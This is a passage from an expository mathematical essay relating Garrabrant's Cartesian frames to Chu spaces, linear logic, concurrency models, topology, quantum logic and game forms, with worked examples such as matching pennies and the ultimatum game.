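| (n, u) | nr | us |
| (n, n) | nr | ns |

This is the frame of the agent that sees the weather before deciding, and the pair (u, n) is its policy u ↔ r. Multiplying it by a third frame, whose single cell is m, gives the frame with the meteor. The result still has four rows, because the agent has only one option in the third frame.

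The sum of the rain and sun frames has four rows and one column, so the agent picks the weather as well as the umbrella. Their tensor has four rows and no columns, because no world is both rainy and sunny. Their ⅋ has one column and no rows.

The sum is also the coproduct of C and D in Chu(W). The coproduct morphism from C to C ⊕ D includes A in A ⊔ B and sends each pair (e, f) to e. It satisfies the adjointness condition because a ◇ (e, f) = a · e. The morphism from D is similar.

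Now let K = (P, Q, •) be any frame with morphisms (g₀, h₀) from C and (g₁, h₁) from D. Define a morphism (g, h) from C ⊕ D to K by letting g act as g₀ on A and as g₁ on B, and letting h(q) = (h₀(q), h₁(q)). For any a in A and q in Q,

g(a) • q = g₀(a) • q = a · h₀(q) = a ◇ h(q),

and the same argument works for B. No other morphism from the sum gives back both of the original ones. Following the inclusion of A with g must give g₀, and the E-component of h must be h₀, with the corresponding conditions for D.

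If a morphism from one frame to another means that the second frame's agent is at least as strong as the first's, then the sum's agent is the weakest one that is at least as strong as both C's agent and D's. By duality, C & D is the categorical product, and its agent is the strongest one that is no stronger than either. An agent who can see the weather is still no stronger than one in the rain frame, because the agent in the rain frame is guaranteed rain and the other has to be ready for sun as well.

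### Proofs as morphisms

To model a logic in a category, we interpret formulas as objects and proofs as morphisms, as Ehrhard (2004) explains in *Web based models of Linear Logic*. For Chu(W), we choose a frame for each variable, and the operations in the table then assign a frame to every formula. A proof that one formula implies another gives a morphism between their frames, and chaining two proofs corresponds to composing their morphisms.

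According to de Paiva and Pratt, it emerged at a 1987 conference in Boulder that several people had independently recognised the multiplicative part of linear logic as the logic of star-autonomous categories. The additive part needs products and coproducts, and Chu(W) has both. In *The notion of Chu space*, Pratt calls linear logic the natural logic of Chu spaces. He finds the essence of its multiplicative part in Barr's categories of 1979 and credits Girard with developing the proof theory.

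The restrictions on premises correspond to missing morphisms. There is always a morphism from C to C & C, which sends a to (a, a) and sends both copies of each column e back to e. But sending a to (a, a) need not give a morphism from C to C ⊗ C. For example, if C is the matching-pennies frame, one column of C ⊗ C gives w₀ when the two options match. Copying would therefore require C to have a column with w₀ in both cells, but C has no such column.

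If C's agent has at least one option, we can still get a morphism from C to C ⊗ C by fixing an option a₀ and sending each a to (a, a₀). But this depends on an arbitrary choice of a₀, so it isn't a general method. The null frame has no such morphism, because null ⊗ null is 0 and there is no morphism from null to 0.

C & D always has a morphism to C that discards D by sending each row (a, b) to a, but C ⊗ D may have none. For example, if C and D are both the two-row umbrella frame, C ⊗ D has no columns. A morphism from C ⊗ D to C would have to send C's two columns to columns of C ⊗ D, so no such morphism exists.

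### Which transformations are proofs?

Every proof gives a morphism for every choice of frames. One can also ask whether every family of morphisms that is uniform across all frames comes from a proof. A model with this property is *fully complete*. Ordinary completeness only requires every valid formula to have some proof, whereas full completeness matches up the proofs themselves. Devarajan, Hughes and colleagues (1999), in *Full completeness of the multiplicative linear logic of Chu spaces*, establish it under the following conditions:

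- The formulas contain only variables, negation, ⊗ and ⅋ (and so ⊸), without the constants 1 and ⊥.
- The Chu spaces have two worlds, 0 and 1.
- The families of morphisms are *binary logical*.

The proofs are *cut-free*, meaning they use no intermediate lemmas. Two proofs count as the same if they link the same occurrences of variables.

The last condition on the list defines "uniform". Category theorists usually require a family to be *natural*, or compatible with every morphism from C to D. Naturality can't be stated for C ⊸ C, which uses C as both input and output, because a morphism from C to D doesn't turn morphisms from C to itself into morphisms from D to itself. A weaker condition, *dinaturality*, does apply, but Pratt had found a dinatural family from A ⊸ A to itself that corresponds to no proof.

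Devarajan and colleagues use relations instead. A relation between frames C and D pairs some rows of C with rows of D, and some columns of C with columns of D. Whenever it pairs row a with row b and column e with column f, it must satisfy a · e = b ⋆ f. A relation has no preferred direction, so it extends to any formula, including C ⊸ C. A family of morphisms is binary logical if it sends related rows to related rows and related columns to related columns.

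The formula A ⊸ A has exactly one proof, the identity, so a logical family for it can't use the flip on the matching-pennies frame, even though the flip is a morphism. To see why, take any frame C and any row a of C. Let K be the frame with the same columns as C and a copy of a as its only row. Relate that row to a, and each column of K to the same column of C. The family must send K's only row to itself, so it must send a to a. The same argument with a one-column frame shows that the family fixes every column of C.

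The formula (A ⊗ A) ⊸ (A ⊗ A) has two proofs, one that leaves the two components in place and one that swaps them. By the theorem, these give the only two logical families. If two agents have the same frame, no other way of mapping their joint options to joint options works uniformly for all frames.

The theorem also excludes a rule called MIX, by which A ⊗ B implies A ⅋ B. The rain and sun frames show that MIX can fail, since their tensor has four rows and their ⅋ has none. But the proof starts from an earlier result by Audrey Tan about *coherence spaces*, the model that led Girard to linear logic, and MIX holds in that model. Devarajan and colleagues use Tan's result to assign each logical family a proof that may use MIX, and then have to show that the proof never needs it.

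They do this with the handshake frame, writing 1 for a handshake and 0 for none. For a suitable class of formulas, a proof is a function with several arguments. If every variable stands for the handshake frame, only the combination in which every argument is "reach out" has a nonzero row. The function must send this combination to "reach out", because the family is logical, and every other combination to "hold back", because a morphism sends a row of zeros to a row of zeros. Changing any one argument from "reach out" to "hold back" in the nonzero combination therefore changes the result, so the proof uses all of its premises and can't need MIX. An induction extends this to the remaining formulas.

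The theorem covers only the case of two worlds, and most Cartesian frames have more. If W is larger, the frames that use only two of its worlds form a copy of the two-world model, with the same tensors and duals. A logical family over W must therefore agree with a single proof on those frames, but the theorem doesn't determine how the family behaves on the others.

The theorem also leaves out the additive connectives, & and ⊕. De Paiva and Pratt report that attempts in 2000 to include them stalled because nobody had a satisfactory way to say when two proofs with additives are the same. Dominic Hughes and Rob van Glabbeek supplied one in 2003. Abramsky and Melliès prove full completeness with the additives in *Concurrent Games and Full Completeness*, but for a model based on games rather than Chu spaces.

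### Exponentials

Linear logic would be too weak to reproduce ordinary reasoning if premises could never be copied or discarded, so Girard adds two *exponentials*. A proof may use a premise !A ("of course A") any number of times, including zero, and ?A ("why not A") is the dual. Ordinary implication from A to B becomes !A ⊸ B. In *Introduction to linear logic and ludics, Part I*, Curien regards this controlled return of copying (contraction) and discarding (weakening) as what characterises linear logic, since others had already studied logics without those rules.

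A star-autonomous category doesn't automatically have exponentials, so Barr describes such categories as a model of a large fragment of linear logic but "not quite" the whole of it. In Chu(W), one can build exponentials from the embedding of sets. Let !C be the frame with the same set of agent options A as C and every possible column. Functions between sets give morphisms between their frames, so copying and discarding are possible. The identity function on A gives a morphism from !C to C, and !(C & D) is the same frame as !C ⊗ !D because the embedding turns products of sets into tensors.

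This repairs the logic but removes all of the agent's power, because the agent of such a frame can ensure nothing except W. The operation is therefore of little use to a modeller who wants to know what an agent can do.

### Strategies and co-strategies

In *Games semantics for linear logic* (1991), Lafont and Streicher described the same triples as games, almost thirty years before Garrabrant. Each game consists of a set of strategies, a set of co-strategies, and an "evaluation bracket" that combines one of each. They proposed the name GAME_K for Chu(Set, K) and interpreted all of propositional linear logic in it, including the exponentials. De Paiva and Pratt credit them with the first paper to relate linear logic to games.

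Coherence spaces illustrate this reading. A coherence space is a set of tokens, some pairs of which are compatible. A strategy is a set of tokens that are all compatible with each other, and a co-strategy is a set in which no two different tokens are compatible. The two sets can share at most one token, and the bracket is 1 if they share one and 0 if they don't. If the space has only one token, the strategy and co-strategy each either contain it or don't, and the bracket is 1 only if both do, which gives the handshake frame again.

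Lafont and Streicher's games have no sequence of moves and no winner. *Games in the Semantics of Programming Languages* contrasts them with later models, such as that of Abramsky and Jagadeesan's *Games and full completeness for multiplicative linear logic* (1994), where proofs are winning strategies. Vannucci, who uses Chu spaces to represent the games of game theory, finds it somewhat curious that logicians had described Chu spaces in the language of two-player games. Lafont and Streicher also called strategies "vectors" and co-strategies "forms", because they wanted to cover vector spaces and topological spaces as well as games. They anticipated Garrabrant's picture of two parties who each choose an option, but they were studying duality in mathematics rather than agency.

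### What Garrabrant uses

Garrabrant takes the operations and constants in the table, and most of their symbols, from linear logic. He avoids the usual notation for negation, C^⊥, because read as an exponent it would mean maps from ⊥ to C, whereas the dual of C consists of maps from C to ⊥. He leaves out the exponentials and the proof theory, and his readers don't need to know any linear logic. Garrabrant and colleagues call the connection between frames and the logic "deep", but leave open whether it will be useful for studying frames.

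A connective can use only the information in the two frames it combines, but teams sometimes depend on more than that. Suppose the worlds in the party example record only whether the party happens, Y or N. After collapse, Jack and Kate have the same frame, shown below.

| | Party is off anyway | Jack's vote decides | Party is on anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack votes for | N | Y | Y |
| Jack votes against | N | N | Y |

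Under majority rule, Jack and Kate together face two possibilities. If Luke votes for the party, one more vote is enough, and if he votes against it, both of them must vote for it. But the tensor of their frames has six columns. Of the four extra columns, Jack alone decides in one, Kate alone decides in another, and neither has any influence in the other two. Garrabrant notes that a different voting system, in which a coin toss can make one randomly chosen voter a dictator, gives Jack and Kate the same collapsed frames and does allow all six columns. So the two frames alone don't determine which columns belong in the team's frame. He therefore defines a *sub-tensor*, which keeps the rows of the tensor but lets the modeller delete spurious columns, and a *sub-sum*, which does the same for ⊕.

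## Chu spaces in concurrency and other fields

Computer scientists, logicians and physicists used Chu spaces long before Garrabrant did. Their matrices and morphisms have the same definitions, but the rows may represent events, points in a space or states of a particle, and in most applications no one chooses a row or a column.

### Events and states

Concurrency is the study of processes in which several things can happen at once. In 1992, Vineet Gupta and Vaughan Pratt represented such processes as Chu spaces over {0, 1}. Each row is an event, which happens at most once, and each column is a possible state of the process. An entry is 1 if the event has happened in that state and 0 if it hasn't. According to de Paiva and Pratt, this work became the basis of Gupta's 1994 thesis, *Chu Spaces: A Model of Concurrency*.

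With two events, a and b, there are four conceivable columns. The column 10, read from top to bottom, is the state in which a has happened and b hasn't. A process consists of the columns it allows. *Transition and Cancellation in Concurrency and Branching Time* (Pratt, 2003) includes three such processes among its basic cases.

| Process | Allowed columns | Missing column |
|---|---|---|
| a and b are independent | 00, 10, 01, 11 | none |
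| a comes before b | 00, 10, 11 | 01 |
| a and b conflict | 00, 10, 01 | 11 |

Without 01, b can't happen first. Without 11, at most one of the two events can happen.

A morphism maps the events of one process to those of another, and each state of the second process must correspond to an allowed state of the first. Sending a to a and b to b gives a morphism from the independent process to "a before b", because 00, 10 and 11 are all states of the independent process. The same map does not give a morphism in the other direction, because the independent process has the state 01 and "a before b" does not.

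### A third value for events in progress

Two print jobs, a and b, can run at the same time if there are two printers, but have to take turns, in either order, if there is only one. A matrix of 0s and 1s can't distinguish these cases, because both allow all four columns.

Pratt therefore adds a third value, written t here, for an event in progress. Two independent events then have nine states.

| | | | | | | | | | |
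|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | t | 1 | 0 | **t** | 1 | 0 | t | 1 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | t | **t** | t | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two cases differ only in the column in bold, which is available with two printers but not with one. Pratt pictures the nine states as a solid square. The four columns without a t are its corners, the four with one t are its sides, and the column with two is its interior, so jobs that take turns have to go around the edge.

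The same method can express a limit on resources. If three children share two ponies, and each child has one ride, there are 3³ = 27 combinations of values. The limit rules out only the one in which all three are riding, which leaves the surface of a cube.

Pratt also proves that no other reading of a two-valued matrix avoids the problem. Suppose a process treats a and b alike and lets both happen. Its matrix must contain 00 and 11, and either both 10 and 01 or neither. Only two matrices meet these conditions, so they cannot distinguish all three possible behaviours: independence, taking turns, and lockstep, in which the two events always happen together.

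The proof assumes that each event has a single row. If an event's start and end had separate rows, only three of the four combinations of values would be possible, because an event can't end before it starts. The two rows would therefore be equivalent to a single row with three values.

A fourth value, ×, marks an event that can no longer happen, which lets the matrix show when a choice is made. Suppose a happens, followed by either b or c. In one process the choice between b and c comes after a, and in another it comes at the start. With the values 0, t and 1, the two processes have the same columns. When × is added, only the first process has the state 100, in which a has happened and both b and c are still possible. The matrix shows when an alternative is ruled out, but it doesn't represent an agent who rules it out.

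Pratt identified his three-valued matrices with acyclic *higher-dimensional automata*, which are built from points, edges, squares and cubes, with one dimension for each event in progress. He defined such an automaton as what remains after cutting pieces from one large cube, but the more general definition allows small cubes to be glued together. *Sculptures in Concurrency* (Fahrenberg, Johansen and colleagues, 2018) proves that some acyclic automata built by gluing can't be cut from any cube, contrary to common belief. Pratt's matrices have no repeated columns, so the progress of each event determines the state, whereas a glued automaton can have two different states in which exactly the same events have happened.

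### Schedules, automata and trains

The matrix for "a before b" can be read by rows or by columns.

| | s₀ | s₁ | s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Row a has a 1 wherever row b does, so b never happens without a. Comparing all the rows gives a schedule, which lists events and the constraints on their timing. Each column has all the 1s of the column to its left, so the process can move from s₀ to s₁ and then to s₂. Comparing columns gives an automaton, which lists states and the steps between them. Transposing the matrix, which swaps agent and environment in a frame, here swaps events and states. Pratt describes events and states as complementary, in that an event changes information but takes no time, while during a state time passes and information stays the same.

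Gupta and Pratt found that two ways of combining processes match operations on Chu spaces. The coproduct ⊕ describes two separate processes running side by side, and the tensor ⊗ describes one process passing through another. In Pratt's example, train a runs ahead of train b along a track on which station c comes before station d. The tensor's events are the four visits of a train to a station. In each state, every train must have visited the stations in order, and every station must have received the trains in order. Six states, each a column of the Chu space, meet these conditions.

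| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a visits c | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a visits d | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b visits c | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| b visits d | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After the first train has visited c, its visit to d and the second train's visit to c can come in either order. With the value t included, the tensor has thirteen columns. Pratt points out that these are the thirteen relations in James Allen's *interval algebra*, a standard system for reasoning about time. Each relation is a way one interval can lie relative to another, such as wholly before it, just touching it or overlapping it. The trains correspond to the two ends of one interval, and the stations to the two ends of the other.

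### Orders, spaces and other structures

A set can be embedded as a Chu space with every possible column. The introductory post *chu are you* treats each column as a permitted colouring of the rows, so a structure on the set is a rule that forbids some colourings.

For a partially ordered set, if p ≤ q, a column with a 1 at p must also have a 1 at q. If the only elements are a and b, with b ≤ a, this rule gives the matrix for "a before b".

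Morphisms between such matrices are exactly the order-preserving functions. Let g be a function from P to Q. A permitted column of Q corresponds to a set U that contains everything above each of its members. Suppose g preserves order. If g(p) is in U and p ≤ q, then g(q) is also in U, so the elements that g sends into U form a permitted column of P. Conversely, suppose g belongs to a morphism and p ≤ q. Let U be the set of elements of Q that are at least g(p). The elements that g sends into U form a permitted column of P, and they include p, so they must include q. Hence g(p) ≤ g(q).

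The morphisms between orders depend on how we turn the orders into matrices. Parente uses the elements of the order as both rows and columns, with a 1 in row x and column y if x ≤ y. The adjointness condition then requires the forward map g and the backward map h to satisfy g(x) ≤ y exactly when x ≤ h(y), and some order-preserving functions g have no such h. One example is the function from a one-element order {z} to an order with two unrelated elements, p and q, that sends z to p. The backward map has to send q to z, but z ≤ z is true and p ≤ q is false, so no morphism has this function as its forward map.

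A topological space consists of a set of points and a collection of its subsets, called *open sets*. The empty set and the whole space are open, and so are all unions and all finite intersections of open sets. A function between spaces is continuous if, for every open set, the set of all points that the function sends into it (its *preimage*) is also open.

To embed a space, let its points be the rows and its open sets the columns, with a 1 if the point is in the set. A morphism from a space X to a space Y consists of a function g on points and a function h that sends each open set V of Y to an open set of X. The adjointness condition says that, for every point x,

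g(x) is in V exactly when x is in h(V).

So h(V) must be the preimage of V. Since h(V) must also be a column, the preimage must be open. A morphism is therefore a continuous function together with its preimage map, a result Parente credits to Steven Vickers.

The smallest interesting example again has the matrix for "a before b". Its points are a and b, and its open sets are the empty set, {a} and {a, b}. Of the four functions from this space to itself, the identity and the two constant functions are continuous. The function that swaps a and b is not, because the preimage of {a} is {b}, which isn't open.

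*Universal topology* (Pratt 1998) describes Chu spaces as generalised topological spaces. Their "open sets" need not be closed under union or intersection, and membership can have more than two degrees. For example, if w₀ is 0 and w₁ is 1, the columns of the matching-pennies frame are 01 and 10, but their union, 11, isn't a column.

More values allow more complicated structures. Groups, in which elements combine by an operation such as addition, need eight values, which *chu are you* describes as the combinations of red, green and blue lights. For every true equation x + y = z, a column must have at least one of these lights on: red at x, green at y or blue at z. The two-element group has 41 such columns out of a possible 64, and a group with four elements has 1,045.

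Every small category (one whose objects and arrows form sets) also embeds, if there is a different value for each of its arrows. An object X becomes a matrix with a row for every arrow p into X, a column for every arrow q out of X, and the composite q ∘ p in each cell. An arrow u from X to Y sends each arrow p into X to u ∘ p, and each arrow q out of Y to q ∘ u. These two maps form a morphism because composition is associative.

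There are no other morphisms. If (g, h) is a morphism from the matrix of X to that of Y, then for every p into X and every q out of Y,

q ∘ g(p) = h(q) ∘ p.

Setting p to the identity of X gives h(q) = q ∘ g(id_X), and setting q to the identity of Y gives g(p) = h(id_Y) ∘ p. Setting both gives g(id_X) = h(id_Y), and this arrow is the u that induces the morphism.

In *The Stone Gamut*, Pratt (1995) arranges mathematical structures on a scale from −1 to 1. Sets are at −1, and their duals, the complete atomic Boolean algebras, are at 1. A set of n elements has n rows and 2ⁿ columns over {0, 1}, and its dual has 2ⁿ rows and n columns. If we treat these matrices as frames, the set's agent can ensure only W, while the dual's agent can ensure any nonempty subset of W.

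Many kinds of structures can be represented as Chu spaces, so being able to represent agents this way is little evidence that the formalism captures something particular to agency.

### Classifications and the flow of information

De Paiva and Pratt describe *Information Flow*, a 1997 book by Jon Barwise and Jerry Seligman, as "yet another independent rediscovery of Chu spaces". Barwise and Seligman call a two-valued matrix a *classification*. Its rows are *tokens*, or particular things, and its columns are *types*, or ways to classify them. In logic, for example, the types are the sentences of a formal language, the tokens are the structures that the sentences might describe, and each entry records whether the sentence is true in the structure.

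Their maps, called *infomorphisms*, satisfy the adjointness condition. But an infomorphism's direction is defined by its map on types, so it is opposite to that of the corresponding Chu morphism. *A mosaic of Chu spaces and Channel Theory* (2018) explains that treating tokens as rows and types as columns restores the usual direction.

Barwise and Seligman wanted to explain how one part of a system can carry information about another. In *Towards an Inferentialist Account of Information Through Proof-theoretic Semantics*, Collinson, Eckhardt and Pym (2026) take a simple example, a thermometer, from the philosopher Fred Dretske. The tokens of one classification are the occasions on which a thermometer hangs in a kitchen. The tokens of another are thermometers at particular moments, and its types are possible readings. A Chu morphism from the first to the second sends each occasion to the thermometer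 at that moment, and sends the type "reads over 30" back to the type "an occasion on which the thermometer reads over 30". A similar morphism connects the occasions to the kitchen's temperature. If the kitchen is over 30 degrees on every occasion when the thermometer reads over 30, the reading carries information about the kitchen.

Such regularities have the form "every token with all of these types has at least one of those types". In *Information Transfer across Chu Spaces*, van Benthem shows that they transfer backward along a Chu morphism but not forward. If every thermometer that reads over 30 also reads over 20, the same is true on every occasion in the kitchen. But the kitchen thermometer may never have read over 50, while another one, in an oven to which no occasion maps, reads 200. An agent that gains a raincoat loses its ability to observe the rain because the morphism likewise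 maps nothing to the new row.

### States and measurements in physics

In Abramsky's matrices of quantum states and yes-or-no questions, a state is a nonzero vector ψ, and a question is a closed subspace S, such as a line or a plane through the origin. The probability of "yes" is the squared length of the projection of ψ onto S, divided by the squared length of ψ.

Multiplying ψ by a nonzero number leaves all these probabilities unchanged. Any vector φ that is not a multiple of ψ has a different row, because the answer to "is the state on the line through ψ?" is yes with probability 1 for ψ and less than 1 for φ. Merging identical rows therefore leaves one state for each line through the origin, which is how physicists define a pure state.

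The morphisms match the physical symmetries as long as the spaces have more than two dimensions and the forward map is injective. Physicists usually require a symmetry to reach every state of the target system, but here that follows from the definition of a morphism.

Buffenoir (2025), in *The logic of quantum mechanics*, starts with a table rather than vectors or probabilities. The rows are procedures for preparing a sample, the columns are tests, and each entry is "yes", "no" or "indeterminate". A state is a class of preparations with identical rows. Buffenoir orders the values by how much information they carry, so "indeterminate" is below both "yes" and "no". If we mix samples from two preparations at random, a test has a certain answer only if it had the same certain answer for both. For example, mixing preparations with the rows (yes, no, yes) and (yes, yes, indeterminate) gives (yes,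 indeterminate, indeterminate).

Earlier versions of quantum logic could not easily describe two systems together. Buffenoir therefore makes a tensor product one of his starting requirements, and proves that the resulting theory has several features of quantum mechanics. One is *Bell non-locality*, in which separated systems show correlations that no theory of purely local causes can reproduce. Another is a *no-broadcasting* theorem, which limits the copying of unknown states. These results use the order on the values and a rule for combining two answers, both of which Chu(Set, W) lacks.

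Abramsky puts chance inside the cells, whereas Garrabrant's frames put it in the columns.

### What carries over to agents

The matrix for "a before b" appeared earlier as the frame for Jack's vote, after collapse, when the worlds record only whether a party happens (1 for a party, 0 for none).

| Reading | Row 0 1 1 | Row 0 0 1 | Columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | event a | event b | nothing has happened; a has happened; both have happened |
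| Topological space | point a | point b | the empty set; {a}; {a, b} |
| Vote | Jack votes for | Jack votes against | the party is off anyway; Jack decides; it is on anyway |

A theorem about the matrix holds under all three readings. For example, the top row has a 1 wherever the bottom row does. Van Benthem includes this relation between rows among his flow formulas, so every morphism preserves it. For the process, the relation means that b never happens without a. For the space, it means that every open set containing b also contains a. For Jack, it means that if he wants a party, voting for one is never worse than voting against. The theorem that morphisms preserve this relation therefore applies to schedules, continuous functions and dominance between acts. Swapping the two rows is also not a morphism under any of the readings.

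The rows mean something different in the frame. A completed run of the process includes both events a and b, but Jack casts only one vote. The process also moves from column to column as it passes through its states in order, while the other voters don't move from "off anyway" to "on anyway". That movement depends on a rule that 0 can change to 1 but not the reverse, and a frame has no such rule.

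The operations also have different meanings in concurrency and in Cartesian frames. A process with one event has the single row (0, 1), and the coproduct (⊕) of two such processes is the four-column matrix for independent events, so ⊕ represents running both processes. In Cartesian frames, applying ⊕ to two agents with that same row gives an agent that picks only one of the two situations to act in.

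Collapse, which merges identical rows, gives physicists their pure states and removes an agent's redundant options. But in concurrency, it combines two distinct events into one if they always occur together, because their rows are identical.

Pratt's *Rational Mechanics and Natural Mathematics* applies Chu spaces to Descartes' problem of how mind and body can interact. The rows represent the body, the columns represent the mind, and the matrix is the means of interaction. Garrabrant also compares his agent to a Cartesian soul, but he puts the agent in the rows. Transposing the matrix turns either arrangement into the other, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one.

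## Frames compared with game forms and effectivity functions

Game theorists call the table of a Cartesian frame a game form. A **game form** consists of a set of strategies for each player, a set of outcomes, and a function that assigns an outcome to every combination of strategies. It leaves out the players' preferences. Allan Gibbard used the term in 1973 in his work on voting, where the strategies are ballots and the outcome is the winning candidate. With two players, a game form is a function g: X × Y → O, which is a Cartesian frame with A, E and W renamed X, Y and O. *On Nash-Solvability of Finite Two-Person Tight Vector Game Forms* (Gurvich and Naumova, 2022) uses this definition with all three sets finite.

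The two theories use the table differently. In a game, the second player has preferences, and much of game theory studies how they interact with the first player's. A frame's columns may instead represent the weather or the agent's own uncertainty. Game theorists normally give every player at least one strategy, which excludes frames such as 0 and ⊤. They keep duplicate strategies unless they use the reduced normal form, whereas Garrabrant works up to biextensional equivalence throughout. Frames also come with morphisms.

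Game forms can also be represented as Chu spaces and given morphisms, though not necessarily the same ones as frames. Vannucci (2024), in *Categories of Games and Chu Spaces*, develops an idea from his 2004 paper *On Game Formats and Chu Spaces*. He gives each combination of strategies a row and each outcome a column, with a 1 where the combination produces the outcome. Matching pennies then has four rows and two columns. Each row fixes what both players do, so the matrix doesn't separate one player's choice from the other's the way a frame does.

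A game form with many players gives a frame for every coalition. The rows are the coalition's joint strategies, and the columns are the joint strategies of everyone else. The coalition of Jack and Luke overlaps with that of Kate and Luke, so Garrabrant's claim in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* that game theory can't represent nontrivial agents that overlap is a little too strong. But the coalitions in a game form are all made up of players from a fixed list, while two frames over the same worlds can overlap without any such list.

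### From the normal form to the extensive form

A game's *extensive form* is a tree that shows who moves when, and what they know at the time. Its *normal form* is a table that shows the outcome for each combination of complete strategies the players could pick in advance. The table is easy to derive from the tree. Garrabrant describes much of his project as going the other way, "trying to infer extensive-form games from normal-form games", although he is interested in the structure rather than the games themselves.

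He illustrates this with the ultimatum game. In a small version, a proposer offers to split $10 either equally or nine to one, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. In the table, the responder is the agent, and each entry gives the proposer's payoff and then the responder's.

| | Equal offer | Unequal offer |
|---|---|---|
| Always accept | (5, 5) | (9, 1) |
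| Accept only the equal offer | (5, 5) | (0, 0) |
| Accept only the unequal offer | (0, 0) | (9, 1) |
| Always reject | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

If we delete the labels, the answer to whether the responder knew the offer before replying depends on what the worlds record. If they record the offer as well as the payoffs, the two kinds of rejection are different worlds, and the frame is the four-row umbrella frame with different names. The responder can then observe, in Garrabrant's sense, whether the offer was equal. If the worlds record only the payoffs, the responder can observe only the trivial sets ∅ and W, because an observable set must contain all of a column or none of it, and (0, 0) is in both columns.

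Swinkels, Mailath and Samuelson (1994), in *Normal Form Structures in Extensive Form Games*, had already identified situations in the normal form where a player can make certain decisions as if they knew that the opponents had chosen from a particular subset of their strategies. The responder is in such a situation even when the worlds are payoffs, because the four rows contain every combination of a reply to one offer and a reply to the other. The subset is a set of columns, so it can still be identified after worlds are merged. Garrabrant's observable sets are sets of worlds, which suits his reluctance to treat the columns as real, but in this example his approach loses the information he wants to recover. Swinkels, Mailath and Samuelson also give an algorithm that builds a tree in which the player actually has the relevant knowledge in every such situation, whenever such a tree exists.

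Without a requirement of this kind, many trees can have the same table. Every table is the normal form of some game in which one player moves first and the other moves without seeing that move, and either player can go first. Sudhölter, Rosenmüller and Peleg (2000), in *The canonical extensive form of a game form Part II. Representation*, single out one tree by requiring, among other things, that it preserve all the symmetries of the table.

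### Forcing an outcome and answering a move

An **effectivity function** lists the sets of outcomes that each coalition can force but omits the strategies that force them, so it contains less information than the table. Hervé Moulin and Bezalel Peleg developed the idea in 1982. For a frame C with at least one option on each side, the function has four entries.

| Coalition | Sets it can force |
|---|---|
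| Nobody | those that contain all of Image(C) |
| The agent | the ensurable sets of C |
| The environment | the ensurable sets of C* |
| Both together | those that share a world with Image(C) |

"Force" has two meanings here, which differ in the order of "for every" and "there is".

- The agent has **alpha** power over S if there is a row a such that, for every column e, a · e is in S.
- The agent has **beta** power over S if, for every column e, there is a row a such that a · e is in S.

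Ensurability is the same as alpha power, which an agent has over a set of worlds when some row lies entirely in the set. Alpha power implies beta power, which requires only that every column contain a world in the set. In matching pennies, the agent has beta power over {w₀} because w₀ appears in every column, but it lacks alpha power because no row contains only w₀.

An agent has beta power over a set S of worlds if it could ensure S when it learns the environment's option before choosing its own. Its rows would then be all the functions from E to A, and one of these rows has all its worlds in S exactly when every column of the original frame contains a world in S. In the two-row umbrella frame, the agent has beta power over nine sets, which are the same nine sets it can ensure in the four-row frame, where it sees the weather.

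Unlike their alpha powers, the beta powers of the agent and the environment can conflict. In matching pennies, the agent has beta power over {w₀} and the environment has it over {w₁}, but the outcome can't be in both sets.

### Tight game forms

A game form is **tight** if alpha and beta power coincide, so that neither side can force more by knowing the other's choice in advance. The agent has beta power over S exactly when the environment can't ensure the complement of S. A frame is therefore tight if, for every set S, either the agent can ensure S or the environment can ensure its complement.

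Gurvich and Naumova define tightness through *response strategies*. A response strategy for the agent picks a row for each column, and one for the environment picks a column for each row. Each strategy produces a set of worlds, and the form is tight if every set the agent can produce this way shares a world with every set the environment can produce. If two such sets are disjoint, let S be the agent's set. The agent can answer every column with a world in S, and the environment can answer every row with a world outside S, so no row guarantees a world in S and no column guarantees a world outside it.

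Matching pennies fails the test for S = {w₀}, and the two-row umbrella frame fails it for S = {ur, ns}. The four-row umbrella frame passes. According to *More on discrete convexity* (2023), every form that isn't tight contains one of three two-by-two tables that aren't tight. One is matching pennies, another has four different outcomes, and the third has the same outcome in two opposite corners and two other outcomes in the remaining corners. A tight form can contain these tables too, as the four-row umbrella frame contains the two-row one.

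Tightness matters to game theorists because it guarantees a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone. For finite two-player forms, Abdou describes tightness as equivalent to having a Nash equilibrium, without randomising, for every choice of payoffs. There is a short proof that a frame that isn't tight has no equilibrium for some payoffs. In such a frame, there is a set S that the agent can't ensure and whose complement the environment can't ensure. Let the agent win if the world is in S, and let the environment win otherwise. At any pair (a, e) that the agent wins, the environment can switch to a column where row a leaves S. At any pair that the environment wins, the agent can switch to a row where column e enters S. So no pair is an equilibrium. The converse takes more work, and with three players tightness is neither necessary nor sufficient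 for an equilibrium.

Tightness also helps determine whether a table comes from a tree. A form is *rectangular* if the cells containing any given outcome form a box, meaning all the cells where some set of rows crosses some set of columns. *Generalizing Gale's theorem on backward induction and domination of strategies* (Gurvich, 2017) restates Gurvich's earlier theorem that a form comes from a tree with perfect information, where players move one at a time and see every earlier move, exactly when it is tight and rectangular. The theorem treats each ending of the tree as a separate outcome. In the ultimatum game, the table is tight and rectangular if the worlds record the offer. With coarser worlds, the table again no longer shows that the game has such a tree. If the worlds are payoffs, the table is still tight, but it isn't rectangular because (0, 0) fills only three of the four cells in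 a two-by-two box.

The two-row umbrella frame is rectangular but not tight, so no game with perfect information, where players move one at a time and see each other's moves, has that table. In *A Logical Framework for Coalitional Effectivity in Dynamic Procedures*, Pauly (2001) uses a table with the same pattern to make the stronger point that no such game even gives the two sides the same alpha powers as the table does.

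Testing for tightness is probably easier than finding a morphism, which is NP-complete. Gurvich and Naumova report that Michael Fredman and Leonid Khachiyan found a *quasi-polynomial* test, whose running time grows only slightly faster than a power of the table's size. They list a full solution as open.

### What effectivity discards

Pauly calls effectivity functions "too crude" to capture every aspect of an interaction. His example is a pair of games, which *A New Game Equivalence and its Modal Logic* (van Benthem, Bezhanishvili and Enqvist, 2017) also uses. To illustrate, suppose Bob will cook either fish or curry, and Alice can join him or stay at home. If she has to reply before he decides, she can choose only from the first two rows of this table, but if she hears what he is cooking before she replies, she can choose from all four.

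| | Fish | Curry |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | home | home |
| Go regardless | fish | curry |
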